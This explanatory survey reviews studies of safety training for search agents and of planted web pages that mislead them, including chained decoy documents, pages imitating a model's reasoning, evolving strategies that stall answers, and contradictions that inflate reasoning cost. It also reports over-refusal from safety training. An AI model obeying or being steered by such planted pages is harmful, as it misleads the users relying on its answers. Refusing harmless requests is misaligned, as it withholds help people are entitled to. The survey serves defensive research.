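An agent can go wrong before it writes an unsafe query or a harmful answer, for instance by splitting a harmful request into several innocent-looking searches. *COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on corrections to individual steps, which it classifies as writing a query, extracting evidence from the results or writing the final answer.

To find steps that need correcting, they start from a harmful request and build a tree of possible runs. Each branch is a different next step. Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs, decides which branch to explore next by choosing the one with the highest value of

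Q + 1.8 × √(ln N / n).

Q estimates how promising the branch is, which in COMPASS means how likely it is to lead to a harmful answer through steps that look innocent. N counts visits to the point where the branches divide, and n counts visits to this branch. Suppose N = 10. A branch with Q = 0.8 and n = 6 scores 1.92, while one with Q = 0.5 and n = 2 scores 2.43. The search takes the second branch because it has explored that branch less.

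Shen and colleagues estimate Q by asking another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to rate each intermediate step, whereas ordinary tree search plays many runs through to the end. When a run ends in a harmful answer, they select the first risky step, the step after it and the final answer. They also select the first highly rated step from some runs that ended harmlessly. A Qwen model then writes a safer version of each selected step. In one published example, a user asks for a statement that disparages homeless people, and the agent plans to search for common stereotypes about homelessness. In the corrected version, the agent searches for the causes of homelessness.

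Training uses these pairs in a method called direct preference optimization. For a given history, it minimizes

−log σ(β × [log(π(safe) / π₀(safe)) − log(π(unsafe) / π₀(unsafe))]).

Here π is the probability the model in training gives a step, π₀ is the probability under a frozen reference model, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the safer step becomes more likely relative to the unsafe one. The coefficient β controls how close the model stays to the reference. Both this stage and an earlier imitation training stage mix safety examples with four times as many ordinary question-answering examples.

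Shen and colleagues used the same three sets of harmful requests as Zhan and colleagues. They also retrained the SafeSearch method for comparison. The next table gives the average percentage of Qwen 7B's answers that were harmful, according to three judge models, and its average accuracy on three sets of trivia questions.

| Version | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-Max | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
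| No search tool | 45.9 | 41.5 | 46.4 | 29.7 |
| Agent without search training | 52.1 | 59.3 | 61.4 | 28.4 |
| Search-R1 training | 57.8 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 34.1 |
| SafeSearch, retrained | 20.0 | 29.2 | 31.7 | 33.1 |
| COMPASS | 18.0 | 24.9 | 27.8 | 35.3 |

COMPASS had a small advantage over the retrained SafeSearch according to all three judges. The advantage was larger on Llama 3.1 8B, where GPT-4o-mini judged 14.6% of COMPASS's answers harmful and 24.8% of SafeSearch's. COMPASS also needed 10,000 questions and 22 hours of GPU time, compared with about 91,000 questions and 175 hours for SafeSearch.

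However, the retrained SafeSearch may be weaker than the original. It answered 29.6% of HotpotQA questions correctly, while Zhan and colleagues reported 39.8% with the same base model. Accuracy here means an exact match with the reference answer, which requires no judge, so the gap must come from the training, the instructions or the sample of questions. The Search-R1 baseline was also lower by a similar amount, which suggests a difference in the general setup. The two papers' harm rates therefore can't be compared directly, and the ranking of the two methods remains uncertain.

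The averages also combine very different results. On the plain requests in StrongREJECT, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 23.6% of COMPASS's answers harmful, hardly fewer than the 25.2% for the same model without a search tool, so COMPASS mostly undid the harm that searching had added. On the tricky prompts in WildTeaming, the rates were 36.8% and 89.0%. Only there did COMPASS improve substantially on the original model, and its safety training used prompts from the same collection.

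Comparisons within the study support correcting intermediate steps. When Shen and colleagues trained Qwen only on corrections to final answers, its rate of harmful answers rose from 14.1% to 20.6% on RRB and from 23.2% to 36.2% on WildTeaming, and its accuracy fell. Training the model simply to imitate the safe steps gave lower harm rates than COMPASS on two of the three sets, including 3.5% on StrongREJECT, but reduced accuracy on TriviaQA, which has single-fact questions, from 45.4% to 32.6%.

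### Harmful searches and harmful answers

Most of these results count harmful answers, but an agent can send harmful queries without giving a harmful answer. SafeSearch reduces harmful searching, mainly by making the agent search less on harmful requests. On StrongREJECT, the agent trained only for correct answers searched in 68.6% of cases, and the SafeSearch agent searched in 4.9%. Without the query scores, the SafeSearch agent searched in 27.9%. Shen and colleagues report that both COMPASS and SafeSearch reduce the number of unsafe queries, and that COMPASS agents take about three steps per harmful request, compared with about five for Search-R1.

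Agents trained with COMPASS still make some such queries. In one published trace, a user asks which over-the-counter medicines could get them high. The agent searches for commonly misused medicines, then for the health risks and legal implications, and then declines the request.

Neither paper tests its agents with an early-search trigger. The SafeSearch agent appears safe partly because it seldom searches on harmful requests, and a trigger would make it search anyway. Scoring its queries may have taught it to write safer ones, but only a test with the trigger could show how safe they would be when it is forced to search.

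Harmful searches seem to affect some models' answers more than others'. Zhan and colleagues used a filter to block unsafe search queries from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent trained for correct answers only. Its harmful answers fell only slightly, from 32.4% to 30.5% on RRB and from 36.3% to 31.1% on StrongREJECT. Much of the harmful material must have come from the model's own knowledge or from searches that the filter didn't block.

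Shen and colleagues got a very different result with Llama, where a query filter reduced harmful answers from the agent trained with Search-R1 from 49.1% to 14.0% on RRB and from 22.5% to 5.4% on StrongREJECT. The StrongREJECT result is slightly below the COMPASS figure of 5.8%. On WildTeaming, harmful answers fell only from 60.2% to 56.6%. Filtering also slowed the agents, with runs on RRB taking up to 11.6 times as long. A query filter might still be worth the delay for plain harmful requests to a model like this Llama.

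### Harmless requests that sound harmful

Training against harmful requests can also make a model refuse reasonable ones. Zhan and colleagues checked this with 300 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound harmful. The untrained agent refused 5.4% of them, and the agent trained only for correct answers refused 1.0%. Training with SafeSearch raised the rate to 12.1%, or to 27.3% without the helpfulness scores.

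Some of these refusals are debatable. One prompt was a request for harmless compounds that produce an effect that looks like a dangerous reaction, for a YouTube video. The agent declined to suggest substances but offered safe ways to create an impressive effect. The benchmark scored this response as a refusal.

Yang and colleagues and Shen and colleagues checked that their agents still answered trivia questions correctly. This is a weaker test, because trivia rarely sounds dangerous. An agent could refuse many borderline questions about medicines or computer security and keep the same score. COMPASS may carry some risk of such refusals, since its training depends on a model's risk ratings for each step. Five AI safety researchers reviewed 48 of the intermediate steps, and they judged only 70% of those that DeepSeek-V3.2 had rated 7 or 8 out of 10 to be high-risk. Some corrections may therefore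 have taught the agent to avoid reasonable steps. The training also includes refusals, because a corrected answer declines the request and then suggests a safe topic.

### Limited protection against planted pages

All three methods address harmful requests from the user, but a planted page can mislead an agent that is answering a harmless one. None of the rewards or corrections depends on whether a page is true. If a false page leads an agent to search for Brazil's election instead of Mexico's, the next query and the answer "Jair Bolsonaro" are both harmless, so a judge of query safety or answer safety would not penalize them.

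SafeSearch agents search less often when a request is harmful, so they would encounter fewer planted pages in those runs. On ordinary questions, the reward still depends on getting the right answer, so the agents have as much incentive to search as before. Like Search-R1, SafeSearch trained its agents only on Wikipedia, which gave them little exposure to forged pages.

COMPASS comes closest to a defense, because it corrects the step in which the agent extracts evidence from search results. If the retrieved text contains something dangerous, such as harmful medical advice, the agent in the corrected step notes the risk and records that it found no relevant evidence. This might help against a planted page with openly dangerous advice. But the agent learned to do this in runs that began with harmful requests, so it may not do the same when such a page turns up during an innocent question.

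## Experiments with planted pages that change the answer

Researchers began planting false documents in retrieval systems before language models wrote their own search queries. In 2024, Zou and colleagues introduced PoisonedRAG, in which an attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, then adds texts supporting that answer to the collection the system searches. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, repeated the attack on five question sets, with one retrieval per question. The systems gave the attacker's answer 62% to 91% of the time, including 81% on HotpotQA. Once models wrote their own queries, an attacker could no longer be sure which queries a planted text had to match, and a model that doubted the text could search again. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *KidnapRAG*, adapted PoisonedRAG's texts to the queries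 that four search agents wrote, but the agents still gave the attacker's answer only 4% to 9% of the time on HotpotQA.

On 2WikiMultihopQA, the attack produced the chosen answer in at most 2% of runs, but it still lowered the share of correct answers by 13 to 23 percentage points. The chosen answer was the same harmful response for every question, and an agent has little reason to accept such a response when the question is whether two plants are both orchids. It might more readily accept a wrong answer of the right kind. Most of the other experiments in this section use false claims that fit the question, and their planted pages succeed far more often.

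### How Dong and colleagues built their test

Dong and colleagues tested what happens when one search result is unreliable and the rest are real. Each test case consists of a harmless question, a specific bad outcome, guidelines for a page that could cause it, and a checklist for judging the response. OpenAI's o4-mini drafted the cases, and the researchers kept only those whose page misled a baseline agent, the small model Qwen3-8B making a single search.

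This filter removed 88% of 2,590 drafts and left 300 cases, 60 for each of the five risks. About 31% of the advertising drafts passed, but only 7% of those for prompt injection and harmful output. The success rates therefore don't measure how often planted pages would succeed in ordinary use.

The choice of baseline agent also changes the rates. In a separate test by Dong and colleagues, GPT-5-mini at its medium reasoning setting produced the bad outcome in 30.9% of runs on the 27 advertising cases that had misled it at its lowest setting, and in 6.2% of runs on the 108 that had misled only Qwen3-8B.

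In each test, GPT-4.1-mini wrote the page and gave it a current date, and the software placed it last among the results of the first search. Each agent ran every case three times.

The researchers tested 17 models, each in up to three designs. The simplest design searches once for the user's exact words. In the tool-call design, the model writes up to three queries of its own. The deep-research design splits the question into smaller ones and searches for up to two of them per round. It runs for at most three rounds and can stop after any round.

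Without the planted page, the agents produced the bad outcomes in 0.81% of runs on average, so the page caused nearly all of the failures.

### Results by design, model and risk

The table gives the attack success rate for eight of the models. Dong and colleagues tested only the first five in the deep-research design.

| Model | Fixed search | Tool calls | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.5% | 77.8% | 57.4% |
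| Qwen3-8B | 85.5% | 70.8% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.1% | 65.8% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8% | 64.8% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 18.9% | 4.9% | 16.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 81.9% | 47.2% | – |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 75.1% | 58.5% | – |
| GPT-5 | 18.4% | 5.0% | – |

The choice of model mattered more than the search design. With a fixed search, GPT-4.1-mini failed almost five times as often as GPT-5. Letting models write their own queries through tool calls lowered the failure rate for every model in the table, though by only two percentage points for DeepSeek-R1. The deep-research design lowered it further for four of the five models, but GPT-5-mini failed three times as often with deep research as with tool calls. The lowest failure rate in the study was 4.6%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with tool calls.

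GPT-4.1-mini's results also varied by type of risk.

| Risk | Fixed search | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 92.8% | 70.0% |
| Biased content | 86.1% | 73.3% |
| Harmful output | 87.9% | 75.6% |
| Prompt injection | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Misinformation | 96.7% | 90.6% |

In the deep-research design, the same model's rate for prompt injection fell to 9.4%, but its rate for misinformation was still 77.2%. That design processes the results of each smaller search separately before it writes the final answer. This processing probably drops instructions hidden in a page but keeps false claims because they look like useful findings.

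Misinformation was the most successful type of attack across models as well. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in web pages, and GPT-5 with tool calls never followed one in this test. But they can't train it to ignore unfamiliar claims, because accurate pages contain those too. Some of the false claims were also very hard to check. One question is about liver damage from Neurozap, a new migraine drug that is apparently fictional, so no genuine page could contradict the planted one.

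Users would have had trouble noticing the failures. A model judge rated how helpful each response would seem to a user, from 0 to 100. With tool calls, the average was 92.2 with the planted page and 91.4 without it.

Models that reason before they answer generally did better, but making GPT-5-mini or Gemini-2.5-Flash reason harder did not clearly improve their results. Similarly, on *SealQA*, a set of questions for which real searches return conflicting or unhelpful pages, more computation did not reliably help GPT-5 or OpenAI's o-series models.

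To find out why GPT-5-mini was so much safer, Dong and colleagues examined summaries of its reasoning from 842 runs with a fixed search. It failed in 15% of the runs where it discussed the credibility of its sources and in 35% of those where it didn't. Warnings in its reasoning against the planted page were not associated with fewer failures. It failed in 19% of the runs with a warning and 14% of those without.

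They also report failures in 151 of the 178 runs in which the reasoning didn't use the search results at all. This figure is probably an error, because their other counts for the same 842 runs include only 150 failures in total. If the paper swapped the failure and success counts in that row, 27 of the 178 runs failed (15%), and using the search results made little difference to the failure rate.

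### Better design or more searches

GPT-4.1-mini's lower failure rate with deep research could come from the design or from the larger number of searches. To separate these explanations, Dong and colleagues gave both designs the same budgets of three, six and nine searches. In one version of the test the agent could stop early, and in the other it had to use the whole budget.

| Agent | 3 searches | 6 searches | 9 searches |
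|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, may stop early | 74.6% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| Tool calls, must use the budget | 49.9% | 43.7% | 36.7% |
| Deep research, may stop early | 63.2% | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| Deep research, must use the budget | 59.4% | 56.4% | 46.2% |

Raising the search limit did not help the tool-calling agent when it could stop early, because it often stopped after too few searches. Forcing it to make three searches lowered its attack success rate by about 25 points, and forcing it to make nine lowered it by about 38. When both agents had to make the same number of searches, the tool-calling agent was safer at every budget. The deep-research agent's advantage in the main results therefore comes largely from using more of its search budget.

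Small differences between these rates mean little. For GPT-4.1-mini with up to three tool calls, Dong and colleagues report 77.8% in the main results, 74.6% in the budget test and 66.6% in two checks of other settings. These figures may differ because the genuine search results changed between tests.

The budget test also favors more searching, since every search after the first returned only genuine pages. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed this advantage by testing agents on a collection in which any search could return a planted page. The collection contained 72,039 real web pages about consumer products and 770 planted pages promoting 154 brands that don't exist. An agent saw only the titles of search results, chose which pages to open, and had at most ten rounds. The failure rate is the share of runs in which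 the final answer recommended a fake brand, even weakly, out of the runs in which the agent came across that brand on a planted page.

Bi and colleagues compared this search loop with a system that searches once, reads the top pages and then answers. They tested two 2026 models, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, each with and without a warning about poisoned pages. The search loop recommended fake brands less often in all four comparisons. This remained true on the questions where both systems encountered a planted page, so the loop's advantage didn't come only from avoiding those pages. More searching can help even when later results may also be bad. The agents became only slightly better, if at all, at recognizing which evidence was unreliable. They may have passed over some fake brands simply because they found other brands with more support.

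### Warnings and filters

Developers often try to protect a model by telling it that some pages may be unreliable. Dong and colleagues added such a reminder to agents with a fixed search and found it largely ineffective. Using GPT-4.1-mini to filter the search results before the agent saw them worked better. It caught 44.2% of the planted pages, which cut the attack success rate roughly in half.

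Dong and colleagues call this a gap between knowledge and action, because GPT-4.1-mini can recognize a bad page when that is its only task but uses the same page when answering a question. The gap explains only part of the problem, since the filter missed more than half of the pages even though nobody had tried to disguise them. It would probably miss more if attackers revised their pages in response to defenses, as the automated attack in *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does.

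Warnings had more effect in the tests by Bi and colleagues. They presented each false claim in three ways: as a bare assertion (as in a personal post), inside a natural-looking guide or review, and with apparent evidence such as ratings, certifications and reports. The table shows failure rates for five of the ten models they tested, first without and then with a warning.

| Model | Bare claim | Guide or review | Apparent evidence |
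|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 37.5% → 10.9% | 32.3% → 24.2% | 35.9% → 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% → 17.2% | 38.6% → 19.6% | 51.6% → 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.9% → 18.8% | 37.7% → 30.6% | 43.8% → 37.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% → 33.3% | 47.6% → 49.2% | 46.8% → 42.9% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.4% → 54.7% | 63.8% → 51.7% | 65.1% → 46.8% |

One likely reason for the difference is that these agents could act on the warning by looking for other sources. With the warning, agents searched for independent evidence about the fake brand and opened a genuine page in about 17% of runs, up from about 2%. They also made 1.8 more tool calls per question on average and used about a quarter more tokens.

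Even with the warning, most agents didn't check. The share that did was 17% for all three kinds of page, yet the average failure rate rose from 28.6% for bare claims to 38.6% for claims with apparent evidence. Agents that had already accepted a fake brand rarely found independent evidence about it afterward. With the warning, they did so in only 23 runs, and they dropped the brand in 17 of those. That is too few runs to show how reliably checking corrects a mistake.

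Turning on reasoning also lowered the failure rate when models got no warning, from 47.8% to 38.1% for Kimi-K3 and from 50.3% to 34.2% for Qwen3.8-27B. Dong and colleagues found no clear gain from raising the reasoning effort of models that already reasoned, so turning reasoning on may matter more than increasing it.

### Pages that have to win a place in the results

When testers insert a page, the model always receives it. Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* measured how much this matters. The study also promotes the protective layer that Salesforce builds for its agents. The researchers tested two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, on 641 BrowseComp questions. They collected plausible wrong answers from other models' failed attempts, then generated a page for each question that presented the wrong answer as meeting all the question's conditions.

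When the researchers inserted this page into the search results, the agents gave the planted answer to about 80% of the questions. The researchers then added the 641 pages to a collection of more than 100,000 genuine documents, so a page reached the agent only if the search tool returned it. The larger model gave the planted answer to 22.9% of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 21.9% to 9.0%. If the agent still gives the planted answer about 80% of the time when it receives the page, it received the page for only about 29% of the questions (0.229 / 0.80).

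An attacker on the open web would rarely know the exact question in advance, so Salesforce also split each question into three facts and planted a page for each one. This less specific attack succeeded on 18.5% of the questions for the larger model.

The difficulty of BrowseComp probably raised all of these rates. The larger model answered only about 22% of the questions correctly without planted pages, so most of the successful attacks behind the 80% rate must have been on questions it would have got wrong anyway. A page that offered a complete answer had little competition. After finding such a page, the agents searched less and reported more confidence in their answers.

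Planted pages succeed less often when the search collection contains plenty of accurate text on the subject. Zhang and colleagues expanded HotpotQA's collection with texts containing the correct answers. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 81% to 20% with a medium-sized addition and to 5% with a large one. The accurate texts took most of the top places in the search results. This protection is weaker for obscure subjects.

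An attacker can avoid much of the competition from other pages by editing one that already ranks well. Zhou and colleagues used edited pages, and the agent took a wrong step on 83.3% of questions in their main test and 75.0% when a real retriever chose the top three results. Their proposed defense, which evens out how the evidence is presented, reduced the rate to 15.3%, or 23.6% against an attacker who knew how the defense worked.

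### A document that imitates the model's reasoning

In *AdversarialCoT*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single document that must compete with others to be retrieved can mislead a reasoning model. They observed that such models often introduce the problem, go through the evidence piece by piece, and then draw a conclusion. Their planted document follows the same steps but reaches a wrong answer. If the attack fails, another model analyzes the target's reasoning and revises the document, up to three times.

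The system retrieved five documents once for each question, so the experiment did not test a search loop. The planted document reached the top five for 97 of the 100 HotpotQA questions. Qwen3 gave the planted answer in 82.5% of those cases, so the attack succeeded on 80% of all questions. The overall success rate for GLM-4.5 was 71%.

Song and colleagues also compared the attack with PoisonedRAG on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1.

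| Planted document | Reached the top five | Misled the model once retrieved | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 99% | 51.5% | 51% |
| Imitated reasoning, no revision | 74% | 75.7% | 56% |
| Imitated reasoning, revised | 91% | 81.3% | 74% |

The paper reports an improvement of up to 23% over earlier attacks, which matches the difference between 74% and 51% in this table. But only the new attack included revisions. Without them, its advantage was 5 points, and on an ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen model it did 5 points worse than PoisonedRAG. Imitating the model's reasoning seems to make a document more convincing but less likely to rank well. Revising the document recovers most of the lost ranking and makes it somewhat more convincing.

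The revised documents were usually less effective on models other than the one Song and colleagues used to refine them. A search agent might also find evidence against such a document in a later search, but Song and colleagues leave search loops to future work.

### The search or hop at which a false page arrives

Salesforce inserted its planted page into an agent's first, second, third, fourth or fifth search and got similar success rates each time. The larger model gave slightly more correct answers when the page came in the fourth or fifth search, but still fewer than with no planted page.

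Dong and colleagues tested an agent that had to make exactly three searches. The planted page changed the answer more often when it appeared in the third search than in the first, presumably because the agent had no searches left to check it. The agents in Salesforce's study could keep searching after they saw the page, but they mostly looked for support for the planted answer. This may be why the timing mattered less in that study.

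Neither experiment shows which hop of a question is most vulnerable. Salesforce's inserted page answered the whole question, so it could mislead the agent at any point in the run. If a page falsifies only one hop, the agent still has to find the rest. In the Martín Ramírez Pech example, one planted page might give the wrong country for his party, and another might name the wrong winner of Mexico's election. Few accurate pages would contradict the first, but a great many would contradict the second. A test comparing hops would need to control for this difference. Otherwise, the effect of a subject's obscurity could look like the effect of its place in the chain.

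Choi and colleagues instead spread one attack over several searches. The agent's first search returns a document that suggests looking up an invented subject. Other planted documents keep the agent on that subject, and the last one supplies the chosen answer. Because nobody else has written about the subject, these later documents have almost no competition. On HotpotQA, this attack produced the chosen answer in 23% to 64% of runs, depending on the model, while PoisonedRAG produced it in 4% to 9%.

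Much of this success comes from spreading the content over several searches. When Choi and colleagues put the same content into one document, the success rate fell from 39% to 12% for an agent based on Qwen2.5-32B and from 51% to 6% for one based on QwQ-32B. In their published traces, an agent that finds a single strange document notices the conflict and returns to the original question, but a chain of documents keeps it from doing so.

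Longer chains worked better only up to a point. Against QwQ-32B, the attack succeeded in 19% of runs with no linking documents, 51% with three and 31% with four. The main results use the best chain length for each model, so an attacker who had to choose a length in advance would probably succeed somewhat less often.

Choi and colleagues also tried existing defenses against prompt injection. For QwQ-32B, repeating the user's request after the retrieved text reduced the rate from 51% to 18%, and marking retrieved text as outside material reduced it to 17%. For Llama-3.3-70B, marking the text reduced the rate from 64% to 22%, but repeating the request did not reduce it (66%).

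### What each attacker knows

The attackers in these experiments have different amounts of information, and some don't have to compete for a place in the search results.

| Experiment | What the attacker knows | How the page reaches the model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, retested by Zhang and colleagues | The question | It has to rank | 62–91% |
| Song and colleagues | The question, the model's reasoning and the retrieved documents | It has to rank | 52–80% for Qwen3 and GLM-4.5 |
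| Dong and colleagues | The question | Testers insert it into the first search | 4.6–90.5% |
| Salesforce, inserted page | The question | Testers insert it into one of five searches | About 80% |
| Salesforce, page in the collection | The question or facts from it | It has to rank | 18.5–22.9% for the larger model |
| Zhou and colleagues | The question and the agent's searches | The attacker edits a page that already ranks | 75.0% with a real retriever |
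| Choi and colleagues | The question and the agent's queries | It has to rank for those queries | 23–78% |
| Bi and colleagues | The type of product | It has to rank, but runs without contact don't count | 26.6–69.4% without a warning |

We can't rank the attacks by danger from these rates, because the tests define success differently and use different questions and models. The two Salesforce rows are the most useful comparison, since they use the same models and questions. They suggest that the success rate can be more than three times as high when the test inserts the pages as when the pages have to rank in search results.

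The attack that Bi and colleagues studied may be the easiest to carry out on the open web. A company that wants to promote a product can expect many people to ask which product of that type is best, so it doesn't need to know anyone's exact question. An attacker who wants to change the answer to a particular multi-hop question has to guess that someone will ask it.

Some products display their searches and part of their reasoning, which attackers can use to refine planted pages. When Choi and colleagues withheld this information from the attacker, the attack's success rate against QwQ-32B fell from 51% to 38% on HotpotQA and from 57% to 30% on MuSiQue. Against a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on HotpotQA, it stayed at 23%. Hiding the reasoning would make some attacks harder, but users could no longer check it for signs that a page has misled the agent.

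## Experiments with pages that block or prolong an answer

A planted page can do harm without producing a wrong answer. If it contradicts the genuine pages, the agent may give no answer, or may reason about the contradiction for so long that a correct answer costs many times as much. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists availability and cost as one of six security goals for such agents. To meet this goal, an agent has to resist attempts to trap it in endless loops or make it spend far more than its task requires.

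### An attacker that learns from its failures

Wang and colleagues measured how often forged pages deceived an agent and how often they stopped it from answering. They tested five models on 100 questions from each of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. The agents searched a fixed collection of about 197 million web pages and received five results per search. In every search, a forged page competed with the genuine pages for a place in those results. The forged page had an advantage because the software attached the user's question to it before measuring how well it matched the search.

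The CREO attack (Contrastive Rollout Evolutionary Optimization) keeps a pool of up to ten general strategies for writing misleading pages. In each round, a language model applies the strategies to training questions, compares successful and failed runs, and writes new versions of the strategies. A new version enters the pool if it works better than a similar strategy or covers different kinds of questions. The attacker knows the correct answers and can read the agent's visible reasoning.

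The defender also knows more than a real one would. The researchers add descriptions of the attacker's strategies to the agent's instructions and tell the agent to be skeptical of pages that match them. In each round, they test the new strategies twice, first against the previous round's defense and then against a synchronized defense that also describes the new strategies. In the first round, the first test has no defense.

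A model judge labels each run, and these labels determine three measures. The adoption rate, which the paper calls the adversarial success rate, is the share of runs in which the agent used the forged page as evidence, even if its final answer was correct. The paralysis rate is the share in which the agent noticed a contradiction caused by the forged page and declined to answer. Accuracy is the share of runs with a correct answer and neither adoption nor paralysis. Two people and two other models checked 100 of the judge's labels, and each agreed with 96 or 97 of them. In all seven disputed cases, the judge underestimated the influence of the forged page.

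The next table gives first-round results for one model, GLM-5.1. AuthChain is an earlier attack that optimizes a page both to rank well and to convince the model.

| Questions and attack | Accuracy | Adoption | Paralysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, no attack | 82% | – | – |
| MuSiQue, AuthChain | 41% | 52% | 7% |
| MuSiQue, CREO | 16% | 20% | 59% |
| MuSiQue, CREO with synchronized defense | 49% | 10% | 39% |
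| HotpotQA, no attack | 92% | – | – |
| HotpotQA, CREO | 30% | 12% | 57% |
| HotpotQA, CREO with synchronized defense | 82% | 3% | 13% |

GLM-5.1's accuracy was 16%, mostly because it declined to answer 59 of the 100 questions due to a contradiction. It used the forged page as evidence for 20 questions, some of which it may still have answered correctly. AuthChain left accuracy much higher but deceived the model more than twice as often.

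The averages over all 15 combinations of model and question set show the same pattern. FactSwap, the other baseline, replaces the answer in a genuine page with a different answer of the same type.

| Attack | Adoption | Paralysis | Combined | Combined, synchronized defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactSwap | 9% | 12% | 20.9% | 18.1% |
| AuthChain | 51% | 5% | 55.7% | 37.5% |
| CREO, round 1 | 27% | 48% | 74.6% | 61.8% |
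| CREO, round 2 | 16% | 49% | 64.2% | 60.5% |
| CREO, round 3 | 16% | 49% | 65.2% | 64.9% |

CREO outperforms AuthChain only because it paralyzes the agent more often. It counts adoption and paralysis equally as successes when selecting strategies, so its selection doesn't favor strategies that deceive the agent over ones that merely stop it.

Most of the damage also came from CREO's initial strategies, before any evolution. On HotpotQA, those strategies reduced Qwen3-Max's accuracy from 92% to 23%, and one round of evolution reduced it only to 20%. Further evolution seems to help the attacker get around a known defense more than it improves the pages in general. When the researchers kept the first defense in place, Qwen3-Max's accuracy fell from 25% in the first round to 15% in the third. With no defense, it fell only from 20% to 18% over the same rounds, a negligible difference with 100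 questions.

### When an agent should decline

Much of the paralysis came from agents following their instructions. These told the agent to read at least three documents, ignore what it knew from training, and refuse to answer if the documents clearly contradicted each other. They also forbade it to judge which document was more credible. The models also ran with their thinking mode switched off. The paralysis rates therefore measure how often a forged page created a contradiction that the agent noticed, not how often an agent free to compare the sources' credibility would have failed to resolve it.

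The ban on using memory also lowered accuracy. Qwen3-Max answered 74% of the HotpotQA questions correctly without any documents, but 20% with search and under attack.

Whether declining is right depends on how likely the answer is to be correct and how much harm a wrong one would do. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs *c*, and declining is worth 0. If the agent's best answer is correct with probability *p*, answering is worthwhile when

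*p* − (1 − *p*)*c* > 0, or *p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the agent should answer whenever it is more than 50% confident. For a question about a drug dose, where a wrong answer might do nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, it should be at least 90% confident before answering. If two equally credible pages gave different doses, the agent would then have good reason to decline, although the user would learn more if it also reported both claims and their sources.

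Most questions in these tests have well-documented answers, so an agent could often settle a contradiction by searching for independent evidence. If the agent must decline whenever sources disagree, anyone who can get a page into its search results can block the answer. Letting the agent weigh sources would prevent this but might lead it to accept more false claims. An experiment that changed only the rule about disagreeing sources could measure both effects.

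A defense can also make a model refuse to answer instead of adopting a false answer, without improving its accuracy. On HotpotQA, the synchronized defense lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's adoption rate from 24% to 7% but raised its paralysis rate from 65% to 82%, while its accuracy stayed at 11%. This is an improvement if a false answer is worse than none, but the accuracy score doesn't reflect it. GLM-5.1 benefited more from the same kind of defense on HotpotQA and usually went on to answer correctly.

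Agents don't always notice a contradiction, or act on it if they do. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) placed one plausible false article at the top of the search results for six leading models. Their accuracy fell sharply, even though they could search freely for truthful pages. They searched hardly any more than usual, and their confidence did not reliably indicate whether they were right. A page can therefore shorten an agent's work if the agent believes it, as Salesforce also found with its planted answers.

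### Filters, separate answers and known strategies

Wang and colleagues also compared several defenses on 100 HotpotQA questions. A keyword filter, which looks for suspicious wording, and a perplexity filter, which looks for text that is improbable under a language model, both made almost no difference. The forged pages were fluent and read like ordinary search results, so the filters had little to detect.

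RobustRAG, an earlier defense, reduced the interference moderately. It processes documents separately and then combines the results, which limits how much one bad document can influence the others. This approach may work poorly for multi-hop questions, because often no single document contains all the facts needed.

Telling the agent about the attacker's strategies worked best, but how much it helped varied greatly by model. The paper describes the figures from this comparison, 53% for Qwen-Turbo and 17% for GLM-5.1, as reductions in interference, but they are probably the rates that remained. In the main HotpotQA tests, the first synchronized defense lowered the combined rate of adoption and paralysis from 71% to 60% for Qwen-Turbo and from 69% to 16% for GLM-5.1.

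GLM-5.1's recovery on HotpotQA also lasted, with accuracy staying between 78% and 82% through the next two rounds even as the attack evolved. A real defender might not do as well, because it wouldn't have the attacker's full list of strategies.

### Contradictions that lengthen reasoning

An attacker may want the agent to answer correctly, because users are less likely to notice an attack that only raises costs. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *CODE*, tested such an attack on five commercial reasoning models. They chose 200 questions with numerical answers from each of HotpotQA and MuSiQue and planted one document per question. Each document gave plausible support for claims that couldn't all be true. The attacker then revised the document's style while monitoring how many tokens the model used to reason.

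The table gives average reasoning tokens on HotpotQA, then the increase and the change in accuracy on both sets.

| Model | Tokens, HotpotQA | Increase, HotpotQA | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Increase, MuSiQue | Accuracy, MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 383 → 7,996 | 20.8× | 50% → 75% | 13.7× | 35% → 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,549 → 10,721 | 6.9× | 57% → 72% | 5.5× | 42% → 70% |
| Qwen-Plus | 2,252 → 55,665 | 24.7× | 54% → 78% | 21.6× | 39% → 70% |
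| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 941 → 9,795 | 10.4× | 50% → 62% | 8.1× | 41% → 56% |
| GPT-5.1 | 447 → 3,376 | 7.5× | 72% → 81% | 5.3× | 51% → 70% |

For every model, reasoning more than doubled on at least 92% of the questions, so the increase didn't come from a few extreme cases. The contradictions caused most of the increase, and the changes in style added a smaller amount.

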